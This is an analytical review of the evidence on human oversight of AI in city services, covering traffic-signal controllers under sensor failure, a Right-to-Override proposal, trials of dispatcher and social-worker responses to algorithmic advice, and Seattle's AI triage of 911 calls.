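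| Simulated traffic | Fixed timing plan | Max-pressure, a quarter of readings missing | Max-pressure, half missing | Half missing, with recovery software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 352 | 1,060 | 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 323 | 1,210 | 912 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 341 | 1,110 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 530 | 1,187 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 410 | 783 | 350 |

With a quarter of the readings missing, max-pressure still beat the fixed plan in Jinan but was slightly worse in Hangzhou. With half missing, trips under max-pressure took roughly two to three times as long as under the fixed plan, which uses no sensors. This is good evidence for automatically returning a junction to its stored plan when too many detectors fail. The right threshold will differ between cities, and each can look for its own by repeating this test on a model of its streets.

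The recovery software beat the fixed plan in three of the five cases and roughly matched it in another. In the remaining case, trips took about two and a half times as long as under the fixed plan. A city that can't tell in advance which case it resembles would be safer with the fixed plan. Li and colleagues also assume that another system has already detected the fault, but faults are difficult to detect when a broken detector reports a believable number.

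Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator, can be even more fragile. When Li and colleagues added the same level of random error to the readings in the first Hangzhou case, average travel time was 971 seconds under one learned controller, compared with 356 seconds under max-pressure.

In *Sim2Signal*, a set of tests, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and moved them to another with deliberate differences. Detector failure typically did less harm than noisy readings or a shorter detection range, even though as many as 70% of lanes could lose their detectors. This need not contradict the earlier results, because these detectors failed lane by lane at random, which usually leaves some working on each road, while Li and colleagues blanked whole approaches. A camera often covers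 every lane of an approach, so a city brain that relies on cameras should prepare for the more severe failure, losing a whole approach at once.

Al Rafi and colleagues also found that remedies for failed detectors could make traffic worse than doing nothing, so cities need to test the remedy as well as the fault. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that one remedy, adding data sent by vehicles, made max-pressure control much less sensitive to missed cars. In the same simulations, the share of cars missed on a faulty lane mattered more than the number of faulty lanes. A maintenance team might therefore do better to repair one detector that misses nearly every car before several that miss only a few.

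### Safety limits and delayed commands

Researchers usually limit a learned controller's choices with some safety rules. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), the AI at each of nine simulated junctions can choose only among eight sets of non-conflicting movements, with five seconds of clearance between sets. These rules exist only in the simulation, so a real junction would still need a controller to enforce them.

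Real controllers are often stricter. Al Rafi and colleagues applied American rules on the order of green signals, some of which ruled out about 43% of the changes the AI could otherwise request. The simulated controller ignored forbidden requests and held the current green, which caused some of the smallest losses in the study. "Action shielding", in which software removes the forbidden options and passes on the AI's highest-ranked legal choice, reduced the losses further. If the losses from safety rules are this small, there is little reason to let an AI relax them.

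Late commands did far more damage, raising travel times more than any other type of mismatch when changes took effect 20 to 60 seconds after the AI requested them. Software that predicted what traffic would be like when the change took effect recovered most of the loss. In approval mode, a person who checks each change also delays it. No people took part in these tests, but a city that wants operators to approve individual changes should train and test its AI with a realistic delay. It could also ask operators to approve whole timing plans in advance.

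Al Rafi and colleagues simulated only vehicles. They left out the time pedestrians need to cross, which can determine the shortest possible green on a wide road.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists demand outside the training data among the main obstacles to using learned controllers on real roads. An evacuation or a closed bridge creates this kind of traffic, so operators are most likely to need a fallback when the city is busiest with other problems.

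### Trials on real roads

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that researchers often compare learned controllers mainly with fixed plans, although signals that respond to detectors are now the normal practice. Simulated gains may therefore overstate what a city would get, and few road trials exist to check them against. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) reported that nobody had yet put a learned signal controller on a real street, and described preparations for a test in Lemgo, Germany.

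Max-pressure and related methods have had only small trials on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues describe a trial at one junction in Jerusalem that cut travel time by about 4% compared with earlier fixed timings. A related method at seven junctions in India and Indonesia reduced delay on some approaches by up to 12% to 30%, depending on the site. In Nesher, Israel, researchers kept a junction's existing order of greens and minimum times, and queues were still shorter than under its previous controller. This trial is the most useful for oversight because it left the lower safety layer in place. None of these trials was large or long enough to show how the methods handle rare failures.

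Li and colleagues connected a learned controller to roadside radars and a commercial signal controller at a real junction for just over nine hours. The AI made a recommendation every second. A roadside computer checked each one against the timing rules, and the commercial controller ultimately determined which lights could change and when. None of the recommendations fell outside the approved plan. The system failed to produce a valid decision in about 70 of 32,389 cycles, so the controller needs a fallback for when no command arrives. The researchers published no effects on traffic, so the test shows that the layers can work together but not that drivers or pedestrians benefited.

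The largest road trial involved speed limits on a motorway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned system with 67 controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system made about 35 million decisions in six months, about one per controller every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report that the crash rate fell by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier crash, fell by 50%, but they call the data preliminary. Traffic signals carry a different risk, since a badly chosen speed limit does not send two streams of traffic across each other's path.

 

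### The Right-to-Override proposal

In all these tests, either engineers or software decided when to step in. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that people outside the operating agency also be able to stop the AI. The proposal covers electricity supply and heating in public buildings as well as traffic signals.

Software would track four measures and call for an override when any of them crossed a threshold. The most distinctive is the disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a chosen group $g$ with the harm to everyone else, $\bar g$:

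$$D=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(g)]/\mathbb{E}[b(g)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(\bar g)]/\mathbb{E}[b(\bar g)]}$$

Here $h$ is the harm, such as customers' unmet electricity demand, and $b$ is a baseline, such as their total demand. If disabled residents lose 6% of their electricity and everyone else loses 4%, the ratio is 1.5. Mushkani suggests a threshold of 1.2. The other measures are a predicted hazard rate (one per 10,000 hours), the time accessibility features are out of service (30 minutes in a day) and a service-quality score that each city defines. All the numbers are illustrative, and cities would set their own.

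| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | A designated city official | Unfair, inaccessible or poor service beyond a threshold | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

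Any resident could request an override, but at the upper two levels only the official or the board could grant one. An engineer could act before all the evidence was available but would have to log the stop for review. Every override would lead to a public notice and a report. For traffic signals, the fallback is a fixed plan with a walk signal in every cycle, no pedestrian red longer than 60 seconds, and priority for buses on certain routes.

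Mushkani pairs this with a "Deliberative Audit Method". Before launch, engineers and community organisations work through scenarios, run the AI in shadow mode and rehearse who would call whom in an emergency. The city then publishes its decision on whether to go ahead. After an incident, reviewers look for causes without assigning blame and publish their findings. The thresholds and fallbacks are kept in a version-controlled file so that reviewers can trace changes. City staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants helped refine the measures and rehearse the procedure, but they did not endorse the numbers.

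### What the simulations found

Mushkani tested the idea on synthetic data in three simulations. In the building simulation, staff kept the heating on for older visitors, which removed two uncomfortable hours and used about 1% more energy. In the power-shortage simulation, the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69 with the same total cut, so other customers lost a share of their electricity about 1.45 times as large as the protected group's. That may be right if the protected group includes people who depend on medical equipment, but the threshold prevents only unfairness to that group.

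The traffic simulation used a four-by-four grid of junctions. It applied the fallback when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passed 60 seconds or bus service became too irregular.

| Measure | AI alone | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| Median vehicle delay | 44.4 s | 50.6 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
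| Mean deviation from bus schedule spacing | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

Mushkani's summary compares the fall in the median pedestrian wait with a 6.0-second rise in mean vehicle delay, but a change in the median doesn't measure the total time pedestrians saved. The mean pedestrian wait, which can be compared with mean vehicle delay, fell by 48.2 seconds, so total waiting time falls unless there are more than about eight vehicles for every pedestrian. The paper gives no traveller counts, so it is unclear whether total waiting time fell on this grid. A city might reasonably accept a net loss of time if the long pedestrian waits were outside a care home.

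The pedestrian figures are also puzzling. If no red lasts longer than 60 seconds and people arrive at random, the average wait at one crossing should be 30 seconds at most, not 54.6. The simulation may have added up waits at several crossings, or the AI may have stayed in control for part of the run. Mushkani does not report how long the fallback was active.

The simulation also did not test human judgement. The algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measure crosses its threshold, whereas the proposed policy requires an official or a board to decide on the longer holds. A real board might take weeks to meet. If the AI resumes control after 72 hours with the same objective, pedestrian waits will probably pass the threshold again. Setting the maximum pedestrian wait in the local controller would be a lasting remedy, because the AI would have to work within that limit.

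### Whether outside holds are safe

Under Mushkani's proposal, people who do not run the signals could stop the AI, but they could choose only fallbacks that engineers had already validated through drills and simulation. Mushkani offers this limit in response to the objection that they could make the streets less safe by stopping the AI at the wrong time.

The reply is convincing about collisions. A board that orders a fixed plan does not change the conflict monitor or the minimum times, so the junction keeps the same basic protection. Li and colleagues also show that a fixed plan can be a much better choice when sensors fail.

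It is less convincing for a hold that lasts 30 days. Engineers may have validated the plan for ordinary weekdays, but a flood could close a main road in the second week. The traffic fallback includes priority for buses but does not mention ambulances, so a city that relies on its AI to clear routes for ambulances would need to keep that function running separately. Mushkani acknowledges that people might use overrides strategically, but does not specify who could lift a hold early in an emergency. The duty engineer is the natural choice, and the city could let that engineer suspend a hold for up to four hours, with the same logging and review requirements that apply to stopping the AI.

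## Experiments on people who supervise automated advice

Experiments on dispatchers, social workers and programmers give some idea of how often people notice that an AI is wrong, and what information they need to notice it. The engineering tests could not show this.

### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the phone and tell the caller to start CPR. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI could help dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service.

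The software transcribed each call and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Once this passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor at once. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software gave no reasons for its predictions.

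Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alerts for one group, while the system recorded the alerts for the other without showing them. After removing false alarms and some other calls, such as those where a bystander had already started CPR, the researchers had 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

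| Measure | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Showing the software's alerts to dispatchers made little or no difference, even though the software was better at finding cardiac arrests. Across all the calls it processed, its sensitivity was 85.0%, against 77.5% for the dispatchers.

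False alarms are one likely reason. The software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest, but there were about 168,000 of those calls and only 1,110 arrests. Its precision was therefore

$$\frac{0.85\times 1{,}110}{0.85\times 1{,}110+0.026\times 167{,}939}\approx 17.8\%,$$

compared with 55.8% for the dispatchers. Someone who has seen more than four false alarms for every real one has good reason to hesitate. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, at the cost of 1,519 extra full emergency responses, or about 28 for each arrest.

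Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not acted on the alerts enough. They wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they wanted software with fewer false alarms. They also suspected that dispatchers had learned from the alerts they saw, which could have improved their performance when the alerts were hidden.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. The researchers had planned for a gain of ten points, but the comparison included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The trial is good evidence that an accurate model does not automatically make its users more accurate, but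 weaker evidence that alerts are useless.

### A second dispatch trial

Few researchers have run a randomised trial like Copenhagen's, although other places, including Seattle, have used similar call analysis. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies and found no other randomised trial. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, looked at AI in emergency dispatch more broadly and found 18 studies from 2021 onwards. Only two were randomised trials, including Copenhagen's.

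Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) ran the other experiment at two Swedish dispatch centres and reported it in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. The trial covered 1,245 occasions when several low-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. Dispatchers pressed a button to compare the patients, and in about half the cases the software marked the one it rated most at risk. As in approval mode, the dispatcher made the decision, after conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later gave the highest score on a standard early-warning scale.

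Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the software nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. But the result barely reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether it is significant. They also stopped the trial early because it had to go into a doctoral thesis, and some dispatchers may have repeated comparisons in the hope of seeing the software's advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial as having a high risk of bias.

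The dispatchers followed the software's advice in 80.9% of cases. If they had always followed it, 72.2% of their choices would have been correct, so on this measure their overrides made their choices less accurate overall. A high override rate therefore does not prove that supervision is good.

The Swedish software may have had more influence because it advised dispatchers when they asked, about a choice they already had to make. The Copenhagen alerts arrived during a conversation, and most were wrong. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a city could test both designs on the same control-room staff.

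### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a traffic operator ignores a stationary queue on camera because no alert has appeared. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when an operator closes a lane that live video shows is clear.

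Dispatchers in the Swedish trial followed the software's advice almost equally often whether its confidence was high (81.7% of cases) or low (80.3%). The software marked its choice in red when its confidence was high and in orange when it was low. Its choices were right 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low confidence.

The dispatchers may have been right to ignore the colours, even though their behaviour looks like automation bias. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had followed all the high-confidence advice and used their own judgement for the rest, they would have been correct 71.8% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the software. Adjusting their trust to the software's confidence might therefore not have helped these patients.

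### Loss of vigilance

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the well-documented finding that people get worse at spotting a rare event as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. A reliable AI creates these conditions because its errors are rare.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people's attention changes when an AI usually works. They gave 36 people a series of programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect that participants could find only by examining the code themselves.

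Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 one task later. The failure seems to have made them more careful for a short time. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects, so asking operators whether they feel alert is a poor way to check their vigilance. Many participants ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect they faced.

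These are small numbers, and programming is quite different from watching a city's traffic. But if the pattern holds in control rooms, operators would be most careful right after a false alert causes trouble, and much less careful soon after that.

### Loss of skill

Cities need people who can still do the work when the AI stops. The most direct evidence on whether people lose that ability comes from doctors who use AI to find growths during colonoscopies.

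*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The study compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because this was a simple before-and-after comparison, a change in the mix of patients could also have lowered the rate.

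A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% once they were again working without it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance without AI had changed significantly.

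The two studies could both be right, because they measured different kinds of growth and the margins of error in the Norwegian trial include a moderate loss of skill. In both studies, doctors still performed colonoscopies by hand, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. A signal engineer whose AI writes every timing plan gets much less practice, so neither result is a good reason for a city to skip manual drills.

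### When people correct bad advice

People can also catch a machine's mistakes, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided unusually good evidence of this. From August 2016, the county's child-protection hotline used a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Workers used the score, along with the call and the family's records, to decide whether to investigate. Cases above a certain risk level were labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them.

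The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that the tool had scored too low, but about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since over half of the underscored cases that workers investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

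Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. They needed a supervisor's approval to override the label, which may have discouraged them from doing so. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed a visit anyway, since even a correct score is only a prediction.

Unlike the tool, the hotline workers could hear the caller and look up the family's original records, where the information was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these factors partly from discussions with county staff, but could not test which mattered most. Newer workers who have always had a score may be less able to spot a bad one.

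A randomised trial in another American county gives stronger evidence that human judgement can add to an algorithm's. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

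The teams did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. Their discussion notes suggest that having the score gave them more time to consider the latest allegation and recent changes in the family. They could also consider whether a visit would help, whereas the tool only predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to calculate this rather than test it, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

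The trial measured whether decisions improved, which is not quite the same as whether people caught the algorithm's errors. Still, together with the Allegheny case, it suggests that supervisors need evidence independent of the system they oversee. An operator who sees only an alert and the camera feed that produced it has little basis for disagreeing with it. Calling a patrol or checking for emergency calls from the same street would provide independent evidence.

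### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments trust human supervisors too much. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they are based on the assumption that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes.

Much of current policy still rests on this first premise. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Hong Kong's promise that people will check every recommendation from its city brain rests on the same premise.

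Green's second premise is that people often cannot do what these policies require. In 2019, he and Yiling Chen ran an experiment in which participants made predictions about defendants, some with an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, reports that participants with advice were more accurate than those without it but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected black and white high-risk defendants differently.

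The evidence since then is more mixed. The Copenhagen trial and the harmful overrides in Sweden support Green, but the child-protection studies do not. *Man and machine* also describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, so failures in the laboratory may poorly predict what trained staff do at work. Green's premise is most convincing where people have little information beyond the AI's output.

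Third, he argues that oversight policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of Avola, a tool that a public register of government algorithms presents as mere decision support because a caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may treat the tool's output as objective and not know enough to spot its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the person in this position can become a scapegoat for failures that designers or managers caused.

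It is hard to prove that agencies would have rejected these systems without the promise of human oversight. But Green's warning does not depend on people always failing, because a city that reassures residents with an untested human check gives them false confidence even if its operators turn out to be good at the job.

### Ways to make supervision work

One reply to Green is to give supervisors better tools. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions those tools should help supervisors meet. Supervisors must be able to change the outcome, know what to do and when, control their own actions, and intend to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies these conditions to screen and job design. At a traffic desk, a cancel button meets only the first condition. An operator who is exhausted, or who mainly wants to clear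 the alerts before the shift ends, may still fail to use it well.

A better screen mainly helps people know when to act, and small additions to it may not be enough. The colours in the Swedish trial had no measurable effect on whether dispatchers followed the advice. Explanations could even backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that explaining each score might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records. The safer design gives people easy access to the evidence itself, including some that the AI did not use.

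Training is another common suggestion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends practising on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm anyone's career. The second recommendation would be hard to follow in a city like Hangzhou, where officials' appraisals reward the data their departments upload. Operators who expect blame for a wrong override, but not for following wrong advice, will learn to follow the advice regardless of their training.

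A city can also plant errors to see whether supervisors notice them. Staff might insert a false crash alert or a poor signal plan into the normal flow, then stop it before it affects the street. If supervisors catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 60% to 86%. Even this rough figure is more informative than a count of overrides, because the city knows which recommendations were wrong.

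Planted errors might also keep people alert, but the results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the effect could wear off quickly, so the errors would need to be frequent. Every planted alert also takes time away from real ones. The test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that people would catch an unfamiliar failure.

Green prefers to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed human oversight. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI in public services, similarly recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can challenge it and what triggers action.

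This standard could keep out useful tools while leaving poor existing practice in place. Copenhagen's dispatchers, for example, missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests without AI. But an agency can gather the evidence as it introduces a tool, as Grimon and Mills did by giving teams the score for a random selection of families. A city could do the same with traffic alerts, showing them to staff on some shifts and hiding them on others.

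### How many alerts one person can check

An agency should first show that its supervisors have enough time. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The agency can use simple arithmetic to check whether its supervisors would face the same problem before a system goes live.

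Suppose a city brain raises 40 alerts an hour and each takes two minutes to check. One supervisor working without breaks can check 30 an hour, which leaves ten. In veto mode, those ten take effect unread. In approval mode, they wait, and after an eight-hour shift the backlog is 80 alerts, or two hours and 40 minutes of work. Sooner or later the supervisor will start approving alerts without reading them.

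A supervisor who reads 75% of the alerts and catches 90% of the errors in them would catch only $0.75\times 90\%=67.5\%$ of all errors, if errors are equally common in the alerts she doesn't read. At the precision of the Copenhagen software, only about seven of the 40 alerts would be real, and checking the 33 false ones would take her 66 minutes.

A second supervisor provides 120 minutes of review time for 80 minutes of work, but alerts do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and checking times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before someone opens an alert:

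$$W=\frac{C}{c\mu-\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of alerts per hour (40), $\mu$ is the number each supervisor can check per hour (30), $c$ is the number of supervisors, and $C$ is the probability that an alert has to wait. With two supervisors, $C$ is about 0.53 and the average wait is 96 seconds. With three, $C$ falls to about 0.18 and the average wait to 13 seconds. A city that staffs only for the average workload will therefore have long delays in its busiest minutes.

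The other option is to send people fewer alerts, but the AI's accuracy does not determine how many it can safely hold back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 40 alerts an hour, those shares would mean about 31 and 24 minutes of checking. One supervisor would have time for either, but holding back the other alerts is safe only if the system sends the right cases for review, since nobody will see the errors in the rest.

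Adding staff does not help when the veto period is shorter than the time one supervisor needs to check a plan. If a detour plan starts after 60 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, the plan will be running before even an idle supervisor has finished checking it.

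## Field records from emergency call and dispatch centres

Staff at emergency call centres often have less than a minute to judge what software shows them, and many centres are adopting AI. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* in early December that 42% of 911 emergency call centres in the United States were using, piloting or evaluating AI.

The figure comes from 740 people who work in emergency communications. Several of them may work at the same centre, and "evaluating" could mean as little as watching a supplier's demonstration. The survey's published summary does not name a sponsor or explain how respondents were recruited, and people interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it. The survey suggests that interest in AI is common, but it is a poor guide to how many centres depend on AI.

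Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. A routine task can still be risky if nobody would notice a mistake in time.

### How soon someone would notice an error

Emergency centres use AI for at least six kinds of work, and the chance of catching an error differs widely between them.

| Task | A harmful error | Who could notice, and when |
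|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A wrong drug or street name enters the record | The call-taker or ambulance crew, within seconds if they read the text |
| Translation | "He can't breathe" becomes "he has a cough" | Often nobody during the call, if neither person speaks both languages |
| Non-emergency calls | A caller with a real emergency stays on the slow line | The caller, but only if they realise it is an emergency |
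| Filtering duplicate reports | A second crash, or news about the first, never reaches a person | The caller, at once; the centre, perhaps never |
| Prompting the call-taker | A very sick patient goes to a slower service | The call-taker, during the call; after that, only someone who follows up the patient |
| Ranking urgency and assigning vehicles | The nearest ambulance stays idle, or the sicker patient waits | A dispatcher with an accurate map, within a minute or two |

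Transcription is fairly easy to check while the speaker is still present. Seattle planned to start a trial in August 2026 of an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. According to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews correct the transcript before a language model extracts the medical details. They then check the extract and copy it into the patient's record by hand. Both checks matter because nobody can edit the emergency record once it is in the records system. The app also corrects the spelling of drug names, which could introduce errors that are harder to spot than a misspelling, such as the correctly spelt name of the wrong drug.

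Emergency calls are harder to transcribe. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, points out that speech software works best when people are calm and is likely to do worse with unusual words such as street names. A call-taker can read the address back to the caller, which takes a few seconds and does not depend on the software.

Reading details back to the caller helps less on a translated call, because the same software translates the read-back and the caller's answer. If the AI translates "chest" as "stomach" for the call-taker, then "stomach" as "chest" for the caller, both may think they have understood each other. A centre could have bilingual staff review a sample of recordings afterwards, but that would be too late to help the caller. For urgent calls, the centre would need a human interpreter available, even though the survey's respondents grouped translation with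 routine work.

Several centres have started by using AI on non-emergency lines. Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, recently began using AI agents to answer theirs. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes plans for a phased introduction at Westcomm Regional Dispatch, with support for several languages. The main danger is that callers may not know how serious a problem is and may, for example, describe the start of a stroke as a dizzy spell. Staff can test for this by ringing the line with scripted emergencies and timing how long the software takes to transfer the call to a person.

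### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle has used AI on emergency calls for longer than most American cities, and it has the fullest public record of how a city supervised that use. Much of that record comes from a Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

In 2019 Seattle's fire department, which handles medical 911 calls, signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, the Danish company whose software was used in the Copenhagen trial. That year a technology officer in the city government warned the department that experimenting with AI on these calls posed equity risks. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists her concerns as bias based on accents, disabilities and race. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily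 Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026).

At first the department used the AI only to check completed calls. Staff could review just a small percentage of them, while the software could check many more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. This was a low-risk way to start, because an error in reviewing a completed call cannot delay an ambulance.

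In 2022 the department began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic or order an ambulance. The department also exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from its response-time standards and stopped tracking how long patients wait for them.

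That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after the department transferred her to the nurse line. She called 911 again several times and later died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

Live prompts began in December 2023. Corti's software now analyses every medical call and displays a message on the dispatcher's screen when it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line. As in approval mode, the dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller, and there is no penalty for ignoring the message.

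OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, links the AI to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". The entry's summary is AI-generated. If the lawsuit concerns Hogan's case, as seems likely, the link is wrong, because she called the year before the prompts started. Her case is still evidence of what can happen to someone on the nurse line, and so of how much harm a wrong prompt could do.

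### What the prompts changed

Corti announced in 2024 that the number of calls going to the nurse line had risen by 50%, and the department's medical director credited its real-time prompts. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. If the prompts caused the whole increase and the mix of calls stayed the same, about

$$\frac{32}{132}\approx 24\%$$

of the callers who went to the nurse line afterwards would previously have stayed with the fire department. Some of them were probably better off with a nurse, and the department may have been sending too few people there before. But the increase is no evidence that the prompts were accurate, because wrong prompts would raise the number of transfers too.

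The department introduced the prompts so that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently. In 2025 the medical director said this had not happened, but he also said the department had validated the system and should next turn it on for more serious calls. By the department's own account, the tool had changed how many callers went to the nurse line without achieving its main purpose, which is a weak basis for extending it to sicker patients.

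A false nurse-line prompt in Seattle can keep an ambulance from someone who urgently needs one, whereas a false cardiac-arrest alert in Copenhagen sends an ambulance to someone who needs it less urgently. Seattle therefore needs high precision to protect the patient on the call. If the software misses a call suited to the nurse line, the caller gets the service they would have had without AI.

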